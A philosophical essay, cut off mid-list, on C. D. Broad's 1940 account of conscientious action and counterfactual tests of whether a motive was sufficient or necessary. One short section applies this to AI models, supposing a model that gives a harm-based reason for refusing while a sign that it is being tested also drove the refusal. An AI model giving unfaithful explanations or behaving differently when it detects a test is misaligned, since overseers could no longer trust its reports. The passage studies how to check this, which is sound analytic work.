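# Knowing whether one acted from conscience, and the counterfactual tests of motive

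## The question and the terms it needs

To act from conscience is, roughly, to do something because one believes that it is right. People who act this way usually have other reasons for doing the same thing. In *Conscience and Conscientious Action*, the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad (1940) described a man who thinks the matter over, decides that he ought to undertake military service, and enlists. He overcomes fear and love of comfort because he believes that enlisting is right and wants to do what is right, and also because he dislikes the idea that his friends might think him a coward. The question is how he could later know which of these motives moved him, given that he had both when he enlisted and cannot go back and face the same choice with only one.

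The example was topical because the British conscription law of September 1939 required men between 18 and 41 to join the armed forces, with exemptions for conscientious objectors among others (UK Parliament, *National Service (Armed Forces) Act 1939*). In March 1940 the Minister of Labour told the House of Commons that 21,349 men had claimed registration as objectors and that local tribunals had heard 8,335 cases by 24 February (Hansard 1940). The law did not define conscience, as the philosopher C. E. M. Joad had pointed out that January in *Conscience Within the Meaning of the Act* (1940). Broad's paper appeared in April, and thirty years later he recalled that the tribunals had prompted him to think the notion through. He offered no advice on whether anyone ought to fight. He thought that moral philosophers have no special information about right and wrong, and that their job is to clarify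 the concepts.

### What Broad meant by a conscience

Broad used "having a conscience" in a wide sense, which requires a person to have and exercise three dispositions. The cognitive disposition is a power to reflect on whether his own past and future actions are right or wrong, whether his motives and character are good or bad, and how different ideals of conduct compare. The emotional disposition is a tendency to feel remorse, guilt or moral approval towards himself, based on the moral qualities he believes his actions and character have. The conative disposition, which concerns striving, is a tendency to seek what he believes good because it is good, and to do what he believes right because it is right. Broad gives the example of someone who made a promise to a person who has since died and so cannot release him from it. Breaking the promise might benefit everyone alive whom it affects,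 and keeping it might injure them, but his belief that breaking it would be wrong may be enough to stop him.

This definition does not depend on a theory of ethics. A Utilitarian, who holds that our one basic duty is to produce as much good and as little evil as we can, may be as conscientious as an Intuitionist, who thinks we can see directly that a promise creates a duty to keep it. An ordinary person with no theory may be just as conscientious. Broad added that people would have consciences in his sense whether Utilitarianism is true or false. Even a sceptic who denies that there are any moral qualities can accept the definition, because beliefs can move people even when they are false. Broad compared him to a disbeliever in ghosts, who can admit that people feel a peculiar fear in rooms they believe to be haunted.

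Broad rejected narrower uses of the word largely because they lose this neutrality. On one such use, conscience is only the ability to detect duties that do not derive from consequences, such as truth-telling, so nobody would have a conscience if Utilitarianism were true. On another, having a conscience requires believing that certain acts are wrong in every conceivable circumstance. John Stuart Mill would then have lacked one, though Broad thought him scrupulously conscientious.

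The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conscience* cites Broad for the claim that conscience is not tied to any particular moral view. It gives the example of abortion, which one doctor's conscience may forbid and another's may demand. An appeal to conscience therefore does little to show that an act is right. Broad accepted the awkward consequence that other people may sometimes be right to stop a conscientious person. He imagined a high-minded official in British India who secures the execution of a high-minded Thug, a member of a brotherhood of robbers and stranglers, for conscientiously practising murder.

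Whether the war is just, then, does not affect whether the man who enlists acts from conscience. Broad did require that he had tried his utmost to learn the facts and to allow for bias, and that he had concluded that enlisting was probably the most right, or the least wrong, of the courses open to him. Even if he met these conditions, his motive for enlisting remains in doubt.

### Motive-components

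A person considering an action has various beliefs about it. In Broad's example, he may believe that it would be unpleasant for himself, please his mother, and break a promise to his father. A belief that attracts him towards the action is a motive-component for it, and a belief that repels him is a motive-component against it. Beliefs that leave him unmoved are not motive-components. If he does it, his total motive is the resultant of all these components, much as several forces on a body combine into one. Broad says that he acts "because of" the components for the action and "in spite of" the components against it.

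The same action can attract a person in one respect and repel them in another. In an earlier analysis, *Analysis of Some Ethical Concepts*, Broad (1928) gave the example of someone who has a vote in filling a post when one of the applicants has done him kindnesses in the past. Voting for this benefactor attracts him as an act of gratitude but repels him as an injustice to another candidate. Broad also held in that paper that an action has a motive only if the agent has compared the alternatives in respects like these. On this view, impulsive acts have causes but no motives, so the question of which motive was at work does not arise.

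The enlisting man acts because of two components and in spite of fear and love of comfort. His belief that enlisting is right, together with his desire to do what is right as such, is the conscientious motive. His dislike of a coward's reputation is a rival motive, a term for any other component that favours the same action. A rival motive in this sense does not oppose conscience. It pushes the same way, and it competes only for the credit. (Broad's formal definition speaks of beliefs, while his example lists a desire, a dislike and a fear. The two fit together if one fills in the missing half: the man believes that his friends will think him a coward if he stays at home, and the belief has some pull on him because he dislikes the prospect.)

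"Because of" is a weak phrase in this usage, since it covers every motive in favour of an act, even one too weak to have changed the outcome. An example with invented numbers shows this, though Broad used none and real motives may not add up so neatly. Suppose fear and comfort pull against enlisting with a combined strength of 5. If conscience pulls the other way with a strength of 6 and dislike of a coward's reputation with 3, the man would have enlisted from conscience alone. If each pulls with a strength of 3, neither would have been enough by itself. In both cases he enlists "because of" both motives, and his friends see the same thing.

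### Three claims about a motive

When the man says that his conscience moved him, he might be claiming any of three things, and evidence for one may not show whether the others are true.

He might mean only that the motive was present. The philosopher Pablo Hubacher Haerle observes in *On Self-Knowledge of Motives* that the gardener in a detective story can have a motive for a murder that the butler committed. A motive of this kind shows only that the action would have made sense for the agent. (Broad's motive-components require slightly more, because a belief counts as one only if it attracts the agent.) The enlisting man can be certain that he thought military service right without knowing whether that thought had anything to do with his signing up.

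Or he might mean that the motive had some influence. Hubacher Haerle borrows a case from G. E. M. Anscombe, the philosopher of action, in which someone who has signed a petition says that admiration for its promoter was one of the things that most influenced him. The signer concedes that admiration is no ground for signing. But he is reporting a cause, so if admiration played no part in his signing, his report is false, however sincere he is. According to Hubacher Haerle, knowing one's motive requires at least a belief that picks out a real causal factor in the action and is not true merely by luck. It does not require knowing all the causes. Hubacher Haerle calls the assumption that each action has a single true cause "the myth of the one true motive". Anyone who asks which motive moved the man risks making that assumption, since both may have moved him.

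However, something can influence an action without being a motive for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes motivating reasons, which the agent takes to favour his action and which guide him in acting, from reasons that only explain what he did. A sleepless night may explain why a man snapped at a colleague, though he never took it as a reason to snap.

The remaining claim is about how much the action depended on the motive. A motive was sufficient if it would have produced the action against the same opposing motives, even without the other motives for the action. It was necessary, or "indispensable" as Broad also puts it, if the agent would not have done the action without it. If the man's conscience was sufficient, it would have overcome his fear and his love of comfort even if he had cared nothing for his friends' opinion. If it was necessary,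 concern for their opinion would not have got him to the recruiting office without it. Broad uses these two properties to classify actions as fully or only partly conscientious. A man who knows only that his conscience had some influence on him does not know whether it was sufficient or necessary. In the invented numbers above, conscience had an influence whether its strength was 6 or 3, but it was sufficient only at 6.

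### Counterfactuals and introspective reports

Claims about sufficiency and necessity are claims about what would have happened if things had been different, which philosophers call counterfactuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes them as conditionals about hypothetical possibilities, such as "if I had struck this match, it would have lit". They differ from conditionals about what is actually the case. Somebody killed President Kennedy, so it is true that if Oswald did not kill him, someone else did. But as far as anyone knows, it is false that if Oswald had not killed him, someone else would have. The man who enlists can confuse the two kinds of conditional. Something led him to enlist, so if it was not conscience, it was something else. It does not follow that something else would have led him to enlist if he had had no conscience.

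Counterfactuals are closely related to the ordinary word "because". Suzy throws a rock at a window and the window shatters, while Billy ties his shoes. We naturally say that the throw caused the damage because the window would not have shattered if Suzy had not thrown the rock, whereas it would have shattered whatever Billy did with his shoes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers now generally agree that this simple analysis of causation needs refinement, though even its critics accept that they must account for the connection between causation and counterfactuals.

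A counterfactual test of a motive is any attempt to judge its role by asking, or finding out, what the agent would have done without it or without rival motives. The answer depends on what we hold fixed. Someone who says that a match would have lit if struck is assuming that oxygen was present, since a match does not light without it. For motives, Broad says to remove the other components in favour of the action and leave the components against it as they were.

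Most people would instead answer the question by looking inward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) defines introspection as a means of learning about one's own mental states while they are going on or very soon afterwards. An introspective report of a motive is an agent's statement of why he acted, made without an experiment or outside records, such as "I enlisted because it was my duty." If the speaker reread his letters from that year or asked his friends how he had behaved, he would be learning about himself from evidence that other people could also use.

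Broad and Joad, both writing in wartime, saw that a person may be wrong about why he acts or believes as he does. Broad noted that we sometimes mistake a desire for comfort or safety for the desire to do what is right, but he denied that such mistakes show moral motives to be unreal. Joad said that he knew it was wrong to torture kittens but could give no reason for knowing it. If pressed, he might say that giving pain is bad and that cruelty leads to more cruelty, but he doubted that these reasons had first convinced him. Joad was discussing a belief and Broad an action, and a man who has to explain his refusal to fight must account for both.

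### Broad's conclusion, and why it extends to AI systems

Broad thought that hardly anyone undertakes or refuses military service from conscience alone, since everyone fears death and wounds and dislikes being thought a coward. Calling such an act conscientious therefore means saying how the agent would have acted without some of his actual motives. For this reason, Broad concluded that a person can seldom be rationally justified in a very strong conviction that his own action was conscientious. He thought judging another person's action must be almost impossible, and he ended by describing the tribunals' questions as ones "to which God alone can know the answer".

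AI systems now give reasons for their conduct too, and the same question arises about them. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says that a model that declines a task should take "the stance of a transparent conscientious objector" (quoted by the blogger Zvi in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*). The model need not give its reasons, but it should be open about not helping.

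Suppose a model refuses a request and gives harm to a third party as its reason. The prompt's mention of that harm may have had no effect on the output, or some effect. It may also have been enough to produce the refusal on its own, even though something else in the prompt, such as a sign that the developers were running a test, also favoured refusal. An explanation is faithful if it names what influenced the behaviour. Broad's definition of conscience requires a capacity for remorse, but one can ask whether an explanation is faithful without deciding whether a language model has that capacity. The model is also easier to study than the man of 1940 in one respect, because an experimenter can sometimes repeat the request without the sign of a test and see whether the model still refuses.

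## How to test whether a motive was sufficient or necessary

Broad considers a person who acts because of three motive-components, a, b and c, and in spite of three others, u, v and w. Component a was sufficient if it would have led him to act despite u, v and w even if b and c had been absent. It was necessary if b and c together would not have led him to act despite u, v and w without a.

We test whether a motive was sufficient by imagining the choice with every other motive in favour of the act removed, and whether it was necessary by removing only that motive. In both tests, the motives against the act stay in place. If a man wonders whether he would have enlisted from duty alone in a war without danger, he is asking about a different choice, because the danger was part of what his sense of duty had to overcome.

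In Broad's enlistment case, only two motives favour enlisting, conscience and the dislike of being thought a coward. Conscience was therefore necessary if that dislike would not have been sufficient alone. To test both motives, the man needs to find out only what he would have done from conscience alone and what he would have done from the dislike alone.

### Broad's definition of a conscientious action

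An action is conscientious, on Broad's definition, if it meets three conditions:

1. The agent has weighed the facts and the alternatives, and has tried his utmost to be informed and unbiased.
2. He has concluded that the action is probably the most right or the least wrong open to him.
3. The conscientious motive was either his only motive for the action or both sufficient and necessary for it.

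The second condition is easy to meet, because Broad says the probability can be high or low, and the chosen action can be much better than the next best or only slightly better. He therefore denies that a person who sets his conscience against the opinion of his society claims to be infallible. Such a person must give full weight to the fact that most people disagree with him, but if he still thinks they are probably wrong, he may act on that opinion even if it falls far short of conviction.

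The first condition is much harder to meet. A man who enlists in a rush of patriotic feeling, without looking into the facts, does not act conscientiously in Broad's sense even if a strong sense of duty moved him. Evidence about what he read and whom he consulted bears on this condition directly, since it concerns what he actually did before he decided. (It may not be entirely free of counterfactuals. To say that he tried his utmost seems to imply that he could not have tried harder.)

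Broad's classes depend mostly on the third condition. If conscience was the only motive for the action, the action was purely conscientious. If there was another motive for it, but conscience was both sufficient and necessary, it was predominantly conscientious. He calls both kinds "fully conscientious". An action was semi-conscientious if conscience was sufficient but not necessary, or necessary but not sufficient.

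Two further classes are contra-conscientious and non-conscientious actions. An action is contra-conscientious if the agent believes that something else open to him would be more right. For example, a man might think that he ought to refuse military service but enlist because he dreads his friends' contempt. His conscience is then among the motives against enlisting. An action is non-conscientious if the agent does it without considering whether it is right or wrong, as is the case with many deliberate actions. Broad adds that some of these are "potentially conscientious", meaning that if the agent had considered the matter, he would have judged the action to be the most right or the least wrong, and would have done it for that reason alone or with other reasons that were superfluous and insufficient.

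### The enlistment case in numbers

Giving the motives made-up strengths makes the mixed cases easier to compare. Suppose, as before, that fear and love of comfort have a combined strength of 5, and that the man enlists if the motives in favour add up to more than 5. He enlists in all four cases below.

| Strength of conscience | Strength of concern for reputation | Enough without reputation? | Enough without conscience? | Conscience was | Broad's class in 1940 |
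|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | Yes | No | Sufficient and necessary | Predominantly conscientious |
| 7 | 6 | Yes | Yes | Sufficient only | Semi-conscientious |
| 3 | 4 | No | No | Necessary only | Semi-conscientious |
| 3 | 6 | No | Yes | Neither | No name |

At 7 and 2, Broad thought it would be absurd to refuse to call the action conscientious merely because a weak and unneeded rival motive was also present. He was less sure about the next two cases. At 7 and 6, the action is overdetermined because either motive would have been enough, so neither conscience nor concern for reputation was necessary. At 3 and 4, neither motive would have been enough without the other. Broad observed that our verdict on these cases depends on what we attend to. In the overdetermined case, we are inclined to call the action conscientious if we focus on the fact that conscience was sufficient, and inclined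 not to if we focus on the fact that it was unnecessary. He settled on the label "semi-conscientious", which leaves open how much moral credit the agent deserves.

Conscience is sufficient if it is stronger than the opposing motives, and necessary if the rival motive alone is not stronger than them. Given that the man enlisted, whether his conscience was necessary depends on how much he cared about his reputation and how frightened he was. His conscience could have had any strength that, together with his concern for his reputation, outweighed his fear. His sense of duty is 7 whether his concern for his reputation is 2 or 6. If he discovers that his conscience was not necessary, he has learnt that he cares a good deal about what his friends think, not that his sense of duty is weak.

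Whether a motive is sufficient or necessary also depends on the strength of the motives opposing it. Suppose conscience stays at 3 and concern for reputation at 6, but the army offers a safe post near home, which reduces the motives against enlisting to 2. Conscience is now sufficient but not necessary. If instead the danger is greater and the opposing motives come to 8, conscience is necessary but not sufficient. When they came to 5, it was neither. His motives for enlisting have the same strengths in all three cases, so asking whether his conscience was strong enough makes sense only if we specify what it had to overcome.

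### The case without a name

At 3 and 6 the man believes that enlisting is right and feels some pull from that belief. But that pull alone would not have led him to enlist, and he would have enlisted without it. An ordinary example is someone who thinks it right to pay his taxes, but who would pay them from fear of prosecution alone and not from duty alone.

Broad gives this case no name in 1940. It is not contra-conscientious, because the man does what he believes to be right. It also doesn't fit Broad's explanation of non-conscientious action, which is that people do many things without considering whether they are right, because this man did consider it. The term might still seem to cover the case, since Broad introduces it just after remarking that many deliberate actions fall outside his other classes.

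The scheme in Broad's 1928 paper does cover this man's case. Broad called a motive "unmixed" if exactly one of the factors in favour would have been sufficient without the others, "alternatively mixed" if more than one would have been, and "conjunctively mixed" if none would. The man's motive is therefore unmixed both at 7 and 2 and at 3 and 6, but at 3 and 6 the sufficient factor is concern for reputation. Broad counted an action as conscientious in that paper only if the sufficient factor was the agent's belief that the alternative he chose was better on the whole than any other.

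With two motives in favour, the 1928 definition picks out the same mixed actions as the class Broad later called predominantly conscientious, but with three it may not. Suppose conscience has a strength of 7 and two rival motives have a strength of 3 each, against an opposition of 5. Only conscience would have been sufficient alone, so by the 1928 definition the man's motive is unmixed and his action conscientious. But the two rivals, with a combined strength of 6, would have been enough without conscience, so in 1940 Broad would have had to call the same action semi-conscientious.

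The earlier paper was also stricter, because it counted the motive for a choice as unmixed only if the same factor was the sufficient one in every comparison with an alternative. Broad pointed out that choosing an action means preferring it to each alternative, and that different motives may settle different comparisons. The man might prefer enlisting to staying at home because he thinks it his duty, and prefer it to joining an ambulance unit because his friends respect soldiers more. Conscience would be sufficient for the first preference and concern for reputation for the second. The 1940 definitions mention only motives for and against the action, so anyone applying them has to decide which alternative the man was turning down.

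### Motives that contribute without being sufficient or necessary

Now suppose the man has three motives for enlisting: conscience, concern for his reputation, and a wish to escape a dull job. Each has a strength of 3, and the opposition is 5 as before. No motive is sufficient, since 3 is less than 5, and none is necessary, since any two add up to 6. If only sufficient or necessary motives could contribute to an action, none of these would have contributed, yet he has no others.

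Lawyers have met the same problem with physical causes. In *Warren v. Parkhurst*, a 1904 New York case, twenty-six mill owners each discharged sewage into a creek above the plaintiff's land. Each discharge was too small to do harm by itself, but the combined stench made the property useless. The court concluded that the defendants had caused the injury together, though none had caused it alone.

Richard Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, justifies this verdict with his NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition contributed to a result if and only if it belonged to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result and would not have been sufficient without it. Suppose it took N discharges, fewer than twenty-six, to ruin the property. Any one discharge together with N − 1 of the others makes a sufficient set, which is no longer sufficient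 without that discharge. So each of them contributed. Requiring the condition to be necessary to the set excludes irrelevant facts. If a woman who carelessly starts a fire has a pink ribbon in her hair, we can add the ribbon to a set of conditions sufficient for the fire, but the set was already sufficient without it.

The test gives a sensible answer about the three motives. Conscience and concern for reputation are together sufficient to overcome an opposition of 5, but concern for reputation alone is not, so conscience contributed. The same reasoning applies to the other two motives.

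It is less clear what to say about the unnamed case, where conscience has a strength of 3 and concern for reputation a strength of 6. Wright would count conscience as a necessary element of a sufficient set, even though concern for reputation is sufficient by itself. He imagines just two polluters, one producing 15 discharges and the other 11, when 15 are enough to do the damage. The second polluter's 11 are necessary to a sufficient set that includes just 4 of the first polluter's. If someone objects that the first polluter produced more than 4, Wright replies that he still produced at least 4. By the same method, conscience at 3 is a necessary element of a sufficient set that also contains a concern for reputation of strength "at least 3".

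A man's dislike of being thought a coward may not have parts in the way that a quantity of sewage does. But unless we divide it in some such way, whether his conscience contributed will depend on how we count his motives, which would be strange. Suppose his dislike, with its strength of 6, consists of a dislike of his friends' contempt, with a strength of 3, and a dislike of his father's contempt, also with a strength of 3. If we count these as two motives, conscience combines with either of them to make a sufficient set, and so it contributed. If we count them as a single motive of strength 6, it did not.

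Wright's version avoids this result, but in the additive model it counts every motive in favour as a contributor, however weak, because we can always describe the others as having just enough combined strength for this one to make the total sufficient. The man therefore learns no more from the test than from Broad's phrase "because of", which already covers every motive for the action. He can say that his conscience played a part in his enlisting, but he still needs Broad's two questions to find out whether he would have enlisted without it, or from conscience alone.

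Wright developed the test from the work of the legal philosophers Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré, who proposed the basic idea in 1959 but held that it did not apply to people's reasons for acting. Wright rejects this restriction. Fumerton and Kress (2001) report in *Causation and the Law* that most scholars think his analysis an improvement on Hart and Honoré's, but that judgement is about the test as a whole and does not settle whether it applies to reasons. Even if it does, the test is hard to apply to motives, because Wright counts a set of conditions as sufficient only if it completes the "if" part of a causal law or generalisation. We know roughly what a fire needs to burn down a house, but nobody has a comparable law for when a particular man will enlist. In the examples above, the rule that he enlists when the total exceeds 5 stands in for such a law.

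### What the additive model assumes

That rule assumes that the strength of every motive can be measured on one scale, so that a pull of duty can be half as strong as a fear of wounds. It also assumes that taking one motive away doesn't change the strength of the others, including the opposing ones. Finally, it assumes that the man always acts when the total is high enough, which leaves no room for chance or weakness of will.

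Real motives may not have fixed strengths that can be added together. A man who resents pressure might feel the pull of duty more strongly once his friends stopped urging him to enlist, so the strength of his conscience would not be 3 both with and without the rival motive. A sum of strengths also cannot show whether a motive contributed to an action, since it may have been strong enough to produce the action but played no part because another motive produced it.

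Broad's definitions do not require motives to add. He calls the total motive a "resultant", which suggests forces, but he asks only two yes-or-no questions. Would the man have enlisted if conscience had been his only motive in favour, and would he have enlisted with all his other motives but without conscience? These questions could have answers even if no one could put a number on any motive. But if motives do not add, we cannot work out the answers from the strengths his motives had when he enlisted.

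### Why a purely conscientious action is different

Broad says that counterfactuals enter into the definitions of predominantly conscientious actions and of both kinds of semi-conscientious action. They do not enter in the same way into the definition of a purely conscientious action. If conscience was the man's only motive for enlisting, we don't need to imagine removing any other motive for it, and the fact that he enlisted despite his fear and love of comfort shows that his conscience was strong enough.

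The claim is also hard to establish because he must be certain that no other consideration attracted him even slightly. He can find a motive by looking inward without being sure that there are no others. Broad himself thought that people may often believe that purely moral motives are moving them when their total motive includes others. And if "attracted" means only that a consideration would have inclined the man towards enlisting had he weighed it alone, then the claim that nothing else attracted him again depends on a counterfactual.

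A man deciding whether to do military service can expect to have a motive besides conscience for whichever choice he makes. If he enlists on grounds of conscience, his fear of death opposes his conscience, but his dislike of being thought a coward supports it. If he refuses on those grounds, the fear supports his conscience and the dislike opposes it. In either case, he can plausibly claim at most that his action was predominantly conscientious.

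## Why the counterfactual is hard to judge

A man who calls his enlisting predominantly conscientious is making a claim about two choices he never faced, one with conscience as his only motive for enlisting and one with only his concern for his reputation. Broad gets from this point to his conclusion about confidence in a single sentence, leaving one premise unstated. In full, the argument is:

1. Whether a motive was sufficient or necessary depends on how the agent would have acted without some of his motives.
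2. An action is fully conscientious only if conscience was the sole motive for it, or was both sufficient and necessary.
3. Conscience is very rarely the sole motive.
4. So anyone who calls his own action fully conscientious is nearly always making a claim about how he would have acted without some motive that he had.
5. People seldom have good grounds for a very strong conviction about how they would have acted without a motive that they had.
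6. So people seldom have good grounds for a very strong conviction that their own actions were fully conscientious.

Step 1 is true by definition, but one can object to how step 2 uses sufficiency and necessity. In *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*, the philosopher Jessica Isserow describes a plausible intuition that what an agent might have done in other circumstances does not determine the moral worth of what she did. Someone who shares it could say that the man acted conscientiously if his conscience in fact moved him, whatever he would have done otherwise. But Isserow argues that the first intuition is hard to combine with another plausible one, that the praiseworthiness of an action is never accidental, because it is non-accidental only if the agent would also have acted well in some other circumstances.

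Broad supports step 3 with the example of military service, but his example of a promise to a dead man counts against it. If nobody else knows about the promise, conscience may be the only motive for keeping it. Step 3 is therefore more plausible for public acts than for private ones.

Step 4 follows from the first three, which leaves step 5, the unstated premise. The fact that the claims are counterfactual is not enough to make it true, because we can be very sure of some counterfactuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) discusses Gretta, who cracks an egg, fries it and eats it for breakfast. We can be very sure that she would not have eaten it if she had not cracked it. If step 5 is true, it must be because of something about motives.

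### Removing one motive may change the others

*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) gives a mathematical account of causes in which each equation stands for a separate mechanism. To judge whether a forest would have burned without lightning, Halpern and Pearl imagine an outside action that sets the lightning to zero and directly affects nothing else, then work out the consequences. Broad's test requires something similar, with the opposing motives also held fixed. But a person's motives may have developed together, so it may not be possible to treat them as separate mechanisms.

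Suppose the man's friends have made it plain for months what they think of men who stay at home, and their stories about the trenches have added to his fear. In the additive model, let his conscience and his concern for reputation each have a strength of 4, and let the opposition be 5, of which the stories account for 2. His conscience alone would have lost to this opposition, so it was not sufficient. But if his friends had never spoken to him about the war, his conscience would have faced an opposition of only 3, and he would have enlisted. He can therefore be right that he would have gone even if his friends had kept quiet, but wrong to conclude that his conscience was sufficient in Broad's sense.

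The same problem arises when we ask whether his conscience was necessary. Perhaps he told his friends that he thought it right to enlist, and they would now despise him for backing out. Without his conscience he would not have told them, and he would have had less contempt to fear. If we remove only his conscience, we have to imagine a man who sees no duty to enlist, but whose friends expect him to because he once told them it was his duty.

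Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses a case with the same structure. Bodyguard puts an antidote in Victim's coffee, and Assassin adds poison, which he would not have done without the antidote. If we take away the antidote, Victim dies if we hold the poison fixed, but lives if we let Assassin respond, because Assassin then adds no poison. Halpern's definition lets us hold the poison fixed, so it counts the antidote as a cause of Victim's survival, though he concedes that this seems unreasonable. Holding the man's fear fixed while removing the friends who increased it may seem unreasonable for the same reason.

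### Which situation to compare

According to the best-known theory of counterfactuals, by the philosopher David Lewis, "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true if some possible world with both A and C is more like the actual world than any world with A but without C. (It is also true if A is impossible.) The man therefore has to find the world most like ours in which he did not mind being thought a coward, and work out whether he would enlist there.

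He might reason that he would have lacked this dislike only if he had grown up among pacifists, in which case he would have thought enlisting wrong. Lewis calls this "backtracking" and excludes it when the question is about causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his standard interpretation typically holds the past fixed until just before the imagined change, which a small violation of the laws of nature then brings about. The man keeps his childhood and his friends, and his dislike vanishes shortly before he decides. But this leaves an odd person, who remembers caring all his life about what people thought of him and suddenly no longer cares. It is hard to say what such a person would do, and the man was probably imagining someone else.

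A less drastic change would be to have the man believe either that his friends will never find out what he chose or that they will respect him whatever he chooses. Whether he would still enlist can depend on which he believes. If he thinks they would respect both choices, he may take their opinion as evidence that staying at home is not wrong, since a conscientious person gives weight to what others think. He would then feel less bound by conscience to enlist. Believing that they will never find out gives him no such evidence.

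Halpern and Pearl accept that their verdicts are relative to a model, and that two closely related models can give different verdicts on whether one event caused another. They regard this as an advantage, because people can then argue about which model better represents what we want to know. Similarly, a man and his critic may agree about his character but disagree about whether his conscience was sufficient, because they are imagining different situations.

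They may also disagree about how strictly to read "sufficient." *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) distinguishes a condition that produces an effect in every context from one that does so in the actual context. Broad uses the second sense, since his test keeps the man's actual fear in place.

Even after we settle on a situation, there may be no definite answer. If decisions are partly a matter of chance, the man might have had a 90% chance of enlisting from conscience alone. It would then be true neither that he would have enlisted nor that he would have stayed at home. Lewis dealt with chancy causes by asking whether the effect would have been much less likely without them. A similar change to Broad's test would make sufficiency a matter of degree.

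### Motives that were sufficient but idle

Suppose the man has resolved to enlist on Friday because it is his duty. On Wednesday a friend sneers at him, and he goes straight to the recruiting office out of shame. Without the sneer, he would have gone two days later out of conscience, even if he had cared nothing for anyone's opinion. His conscience was sufficient to make him enlist, but it was not why he went on Wednesday.

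Philosophers call this preemption. In their standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the place where the bottle stood. The bottle would have shattered even without Suzy's throw, but her throw is still what broke it.

One could reply that enlisting on Wednesday is a different action from enlisting on Friday, so his conscience was not sufficient for what he did. Lewis resisted this kind of reply as a general policy. If a death at a different time were a different death, then when a poison kills more slowly on a full stomach, the victim's dinner would be one of the causes of the death.

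Halpern's solution is to hold fixed some of what actually happened. Billy's rock never hit the intact bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. Billy's throw was not, because no actual fact we could hold fixed makes the bottle's survival depend on it. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) still allows only actual facts to be held fixed, so we may not suppose that Suzy's rock missed. In the recruiting office case, we can hold fixed the fact that the man did not go there on Friday. He then never enlists without the sneer, but he still enlists on Wednesday without his conscience if shame alone was enough to send him.

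Broad's two questions put this man in the same semi-conscientious class as someone moved by duty and shame together, when either would have been enough. To tell the two cases apart, we need a fact that would differ depending on which motives led to the act. Halpern and Pearl give the example of a court that decides which of two gunmen killed a victim by looking at the side on which the bullet entered. The day the man enlisted may be such a fact, but if both motives come to mind at the same moment, there may be no fact that distinguishes the cases.

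Preemption is a problem for someone who infers from "my conscience would have been enough" that his conscience moved him. Necessity is better evidence that it did. Halpern proves that if an effect would not have happened without some event, that event counts as a cause on all three versions of his definition. So if the man would not have acted without his conscience, it was not idle. Preemption therefore cannot make conscience idle in a predominantly conscientious action.

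Some philosophers deny that someone can have a motive without being moved by it. Ferguson (2012), in *Kant on Duty in the Groundwork*, reports Noa Latham's argument that we cannot make sense of an agent who has several motives but is moved by only one of them. Ferguson rejects Latham's conclusion that an action has moral worth only if duty is the sole motive.

A case Lewis discussed suggests how one motive could act alone. A major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" at the same time, and the soldiers advance because they obey the senior officer. They would have acted differently if the major had given a different order, but not if the sergeant had. The enlisting man could ask himself whether he would have joined an ambulance unit if he had thought that was his duty, while his friends still admired only soldiers. If so, his conscience had the same role as the major. This is evidence about which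 motive moved him, but he has to judge another counterfactual to get it.

### Judging with the motive still in place

The man also has to answer these questions while he still has the motive that he is trying to imagine away. Someone who knows the answer to a riddle is badly placed to say how long it would have taken him to solve it. (A language model is in a similar position if it has to say what it would have answered without a hint that is still in its prompt.)

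A dislike of being thought a coward is especially awkward because it gives him a reason to prefer one answer. If he concludes that he would have stayed at home had nobody been watching, he comes close to calling himself a coward. Hubacher Haerle warns that we want to look good even to ourselves, and that this desire can distort our inquiries into our motives. The man may also underestimate the fear his conscience had to overcome, because he no longer feels it when he asks the question years later in an armchair.

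### How doubts about the two questions combine

Suppose he is nevertheless 80% sure that his conscience alone would have been enough, and 80% sure that his concern for reputation alone would not have been. Out of a hundred equally likely possibilities, his conscience would have been too weak in twenty, and his concern for reputation would have been enough in twenty. He is right on both counts in eighty possibilities if these are the same twenty, but in only sixty if the two sets don't overlap. If the two judgements are independent, he should be 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% sure that his conscience was both sufficient and necessary.

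The two judgements may well not be independent. If he is unsure how frightened he was, more fear makes it less likely that his conscience was sufficient but more likely that it was necessary, which pushes the figure towards 60%. If he is unsure whether he generally puts principle before reputation, the two judgements tend to be right or wrong together, which pushes it towards 80%.

Broad's definition also requires him to have tried his utmost to be informed and unbiased. If he is 90% sure that he did, and all three judgements are independent, his confidence that the action was predominantly conscientious falls to about 58%. Even if he is certain that he did, he must be about 97.5% sure of each of the other two judgements to be 95% sure overall.

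He can be much more confident of the weaker claim that his conscience was sufficient, necessary or both. If the two original judgements are independent, there is only a 4% chance that it was neither, so he can be 96% sure of this claim. If he also met Broad's other conditions, he can be equally sure that his action was at least semi-conscientious. A cynic who says that his conscience was neither sufficient nor necessary is also making a counterfactual claim, and on these figures it is very probably false.

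### Evidence from past occasions

The best reply to Broad is that step 5 is false of many ordinary actions. A mother who pulls her child out of a pond in front of the neighbours can be sure that she would have done it if they had not been there. A man who returns a borrowed umbrella can be almost as sure that he would have returned it without the threat of embarrassment, because he was hardly tempted to keep it. Counterfactuals about ourselves are easy to judge when one motive is far stronger than everything against it, but hard when the opposing motives are strong, as they are for someone deciding whether to go to war.

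Harder cases need evidence, and past occasions without the rival motive can provide it. Suppose a man hands in a wallet full of money while a friend is with him, and wonders whether he would have done so alone. He has found a wallet while alone four times before, and handed it in each time. Let *p* be the probability that he hands in a wallet he finds while alone. If he starts by treating every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior), his four right acts weight each value in proportion to *p*⁴. The average value of *p* is then 5/6, so he should be about 83% sure that he would have handed in the wallet this time without his friend. With this prior, after *s* right acts on *n* occasions, the probability of a right act on the next is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

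This calculation makes several assumptions:

- The probability *p* is the same on every occasion, including this one, and given *p* the outcomes are independent. If this wallet held ten times as much money as the others, he had more temptation to overcome.
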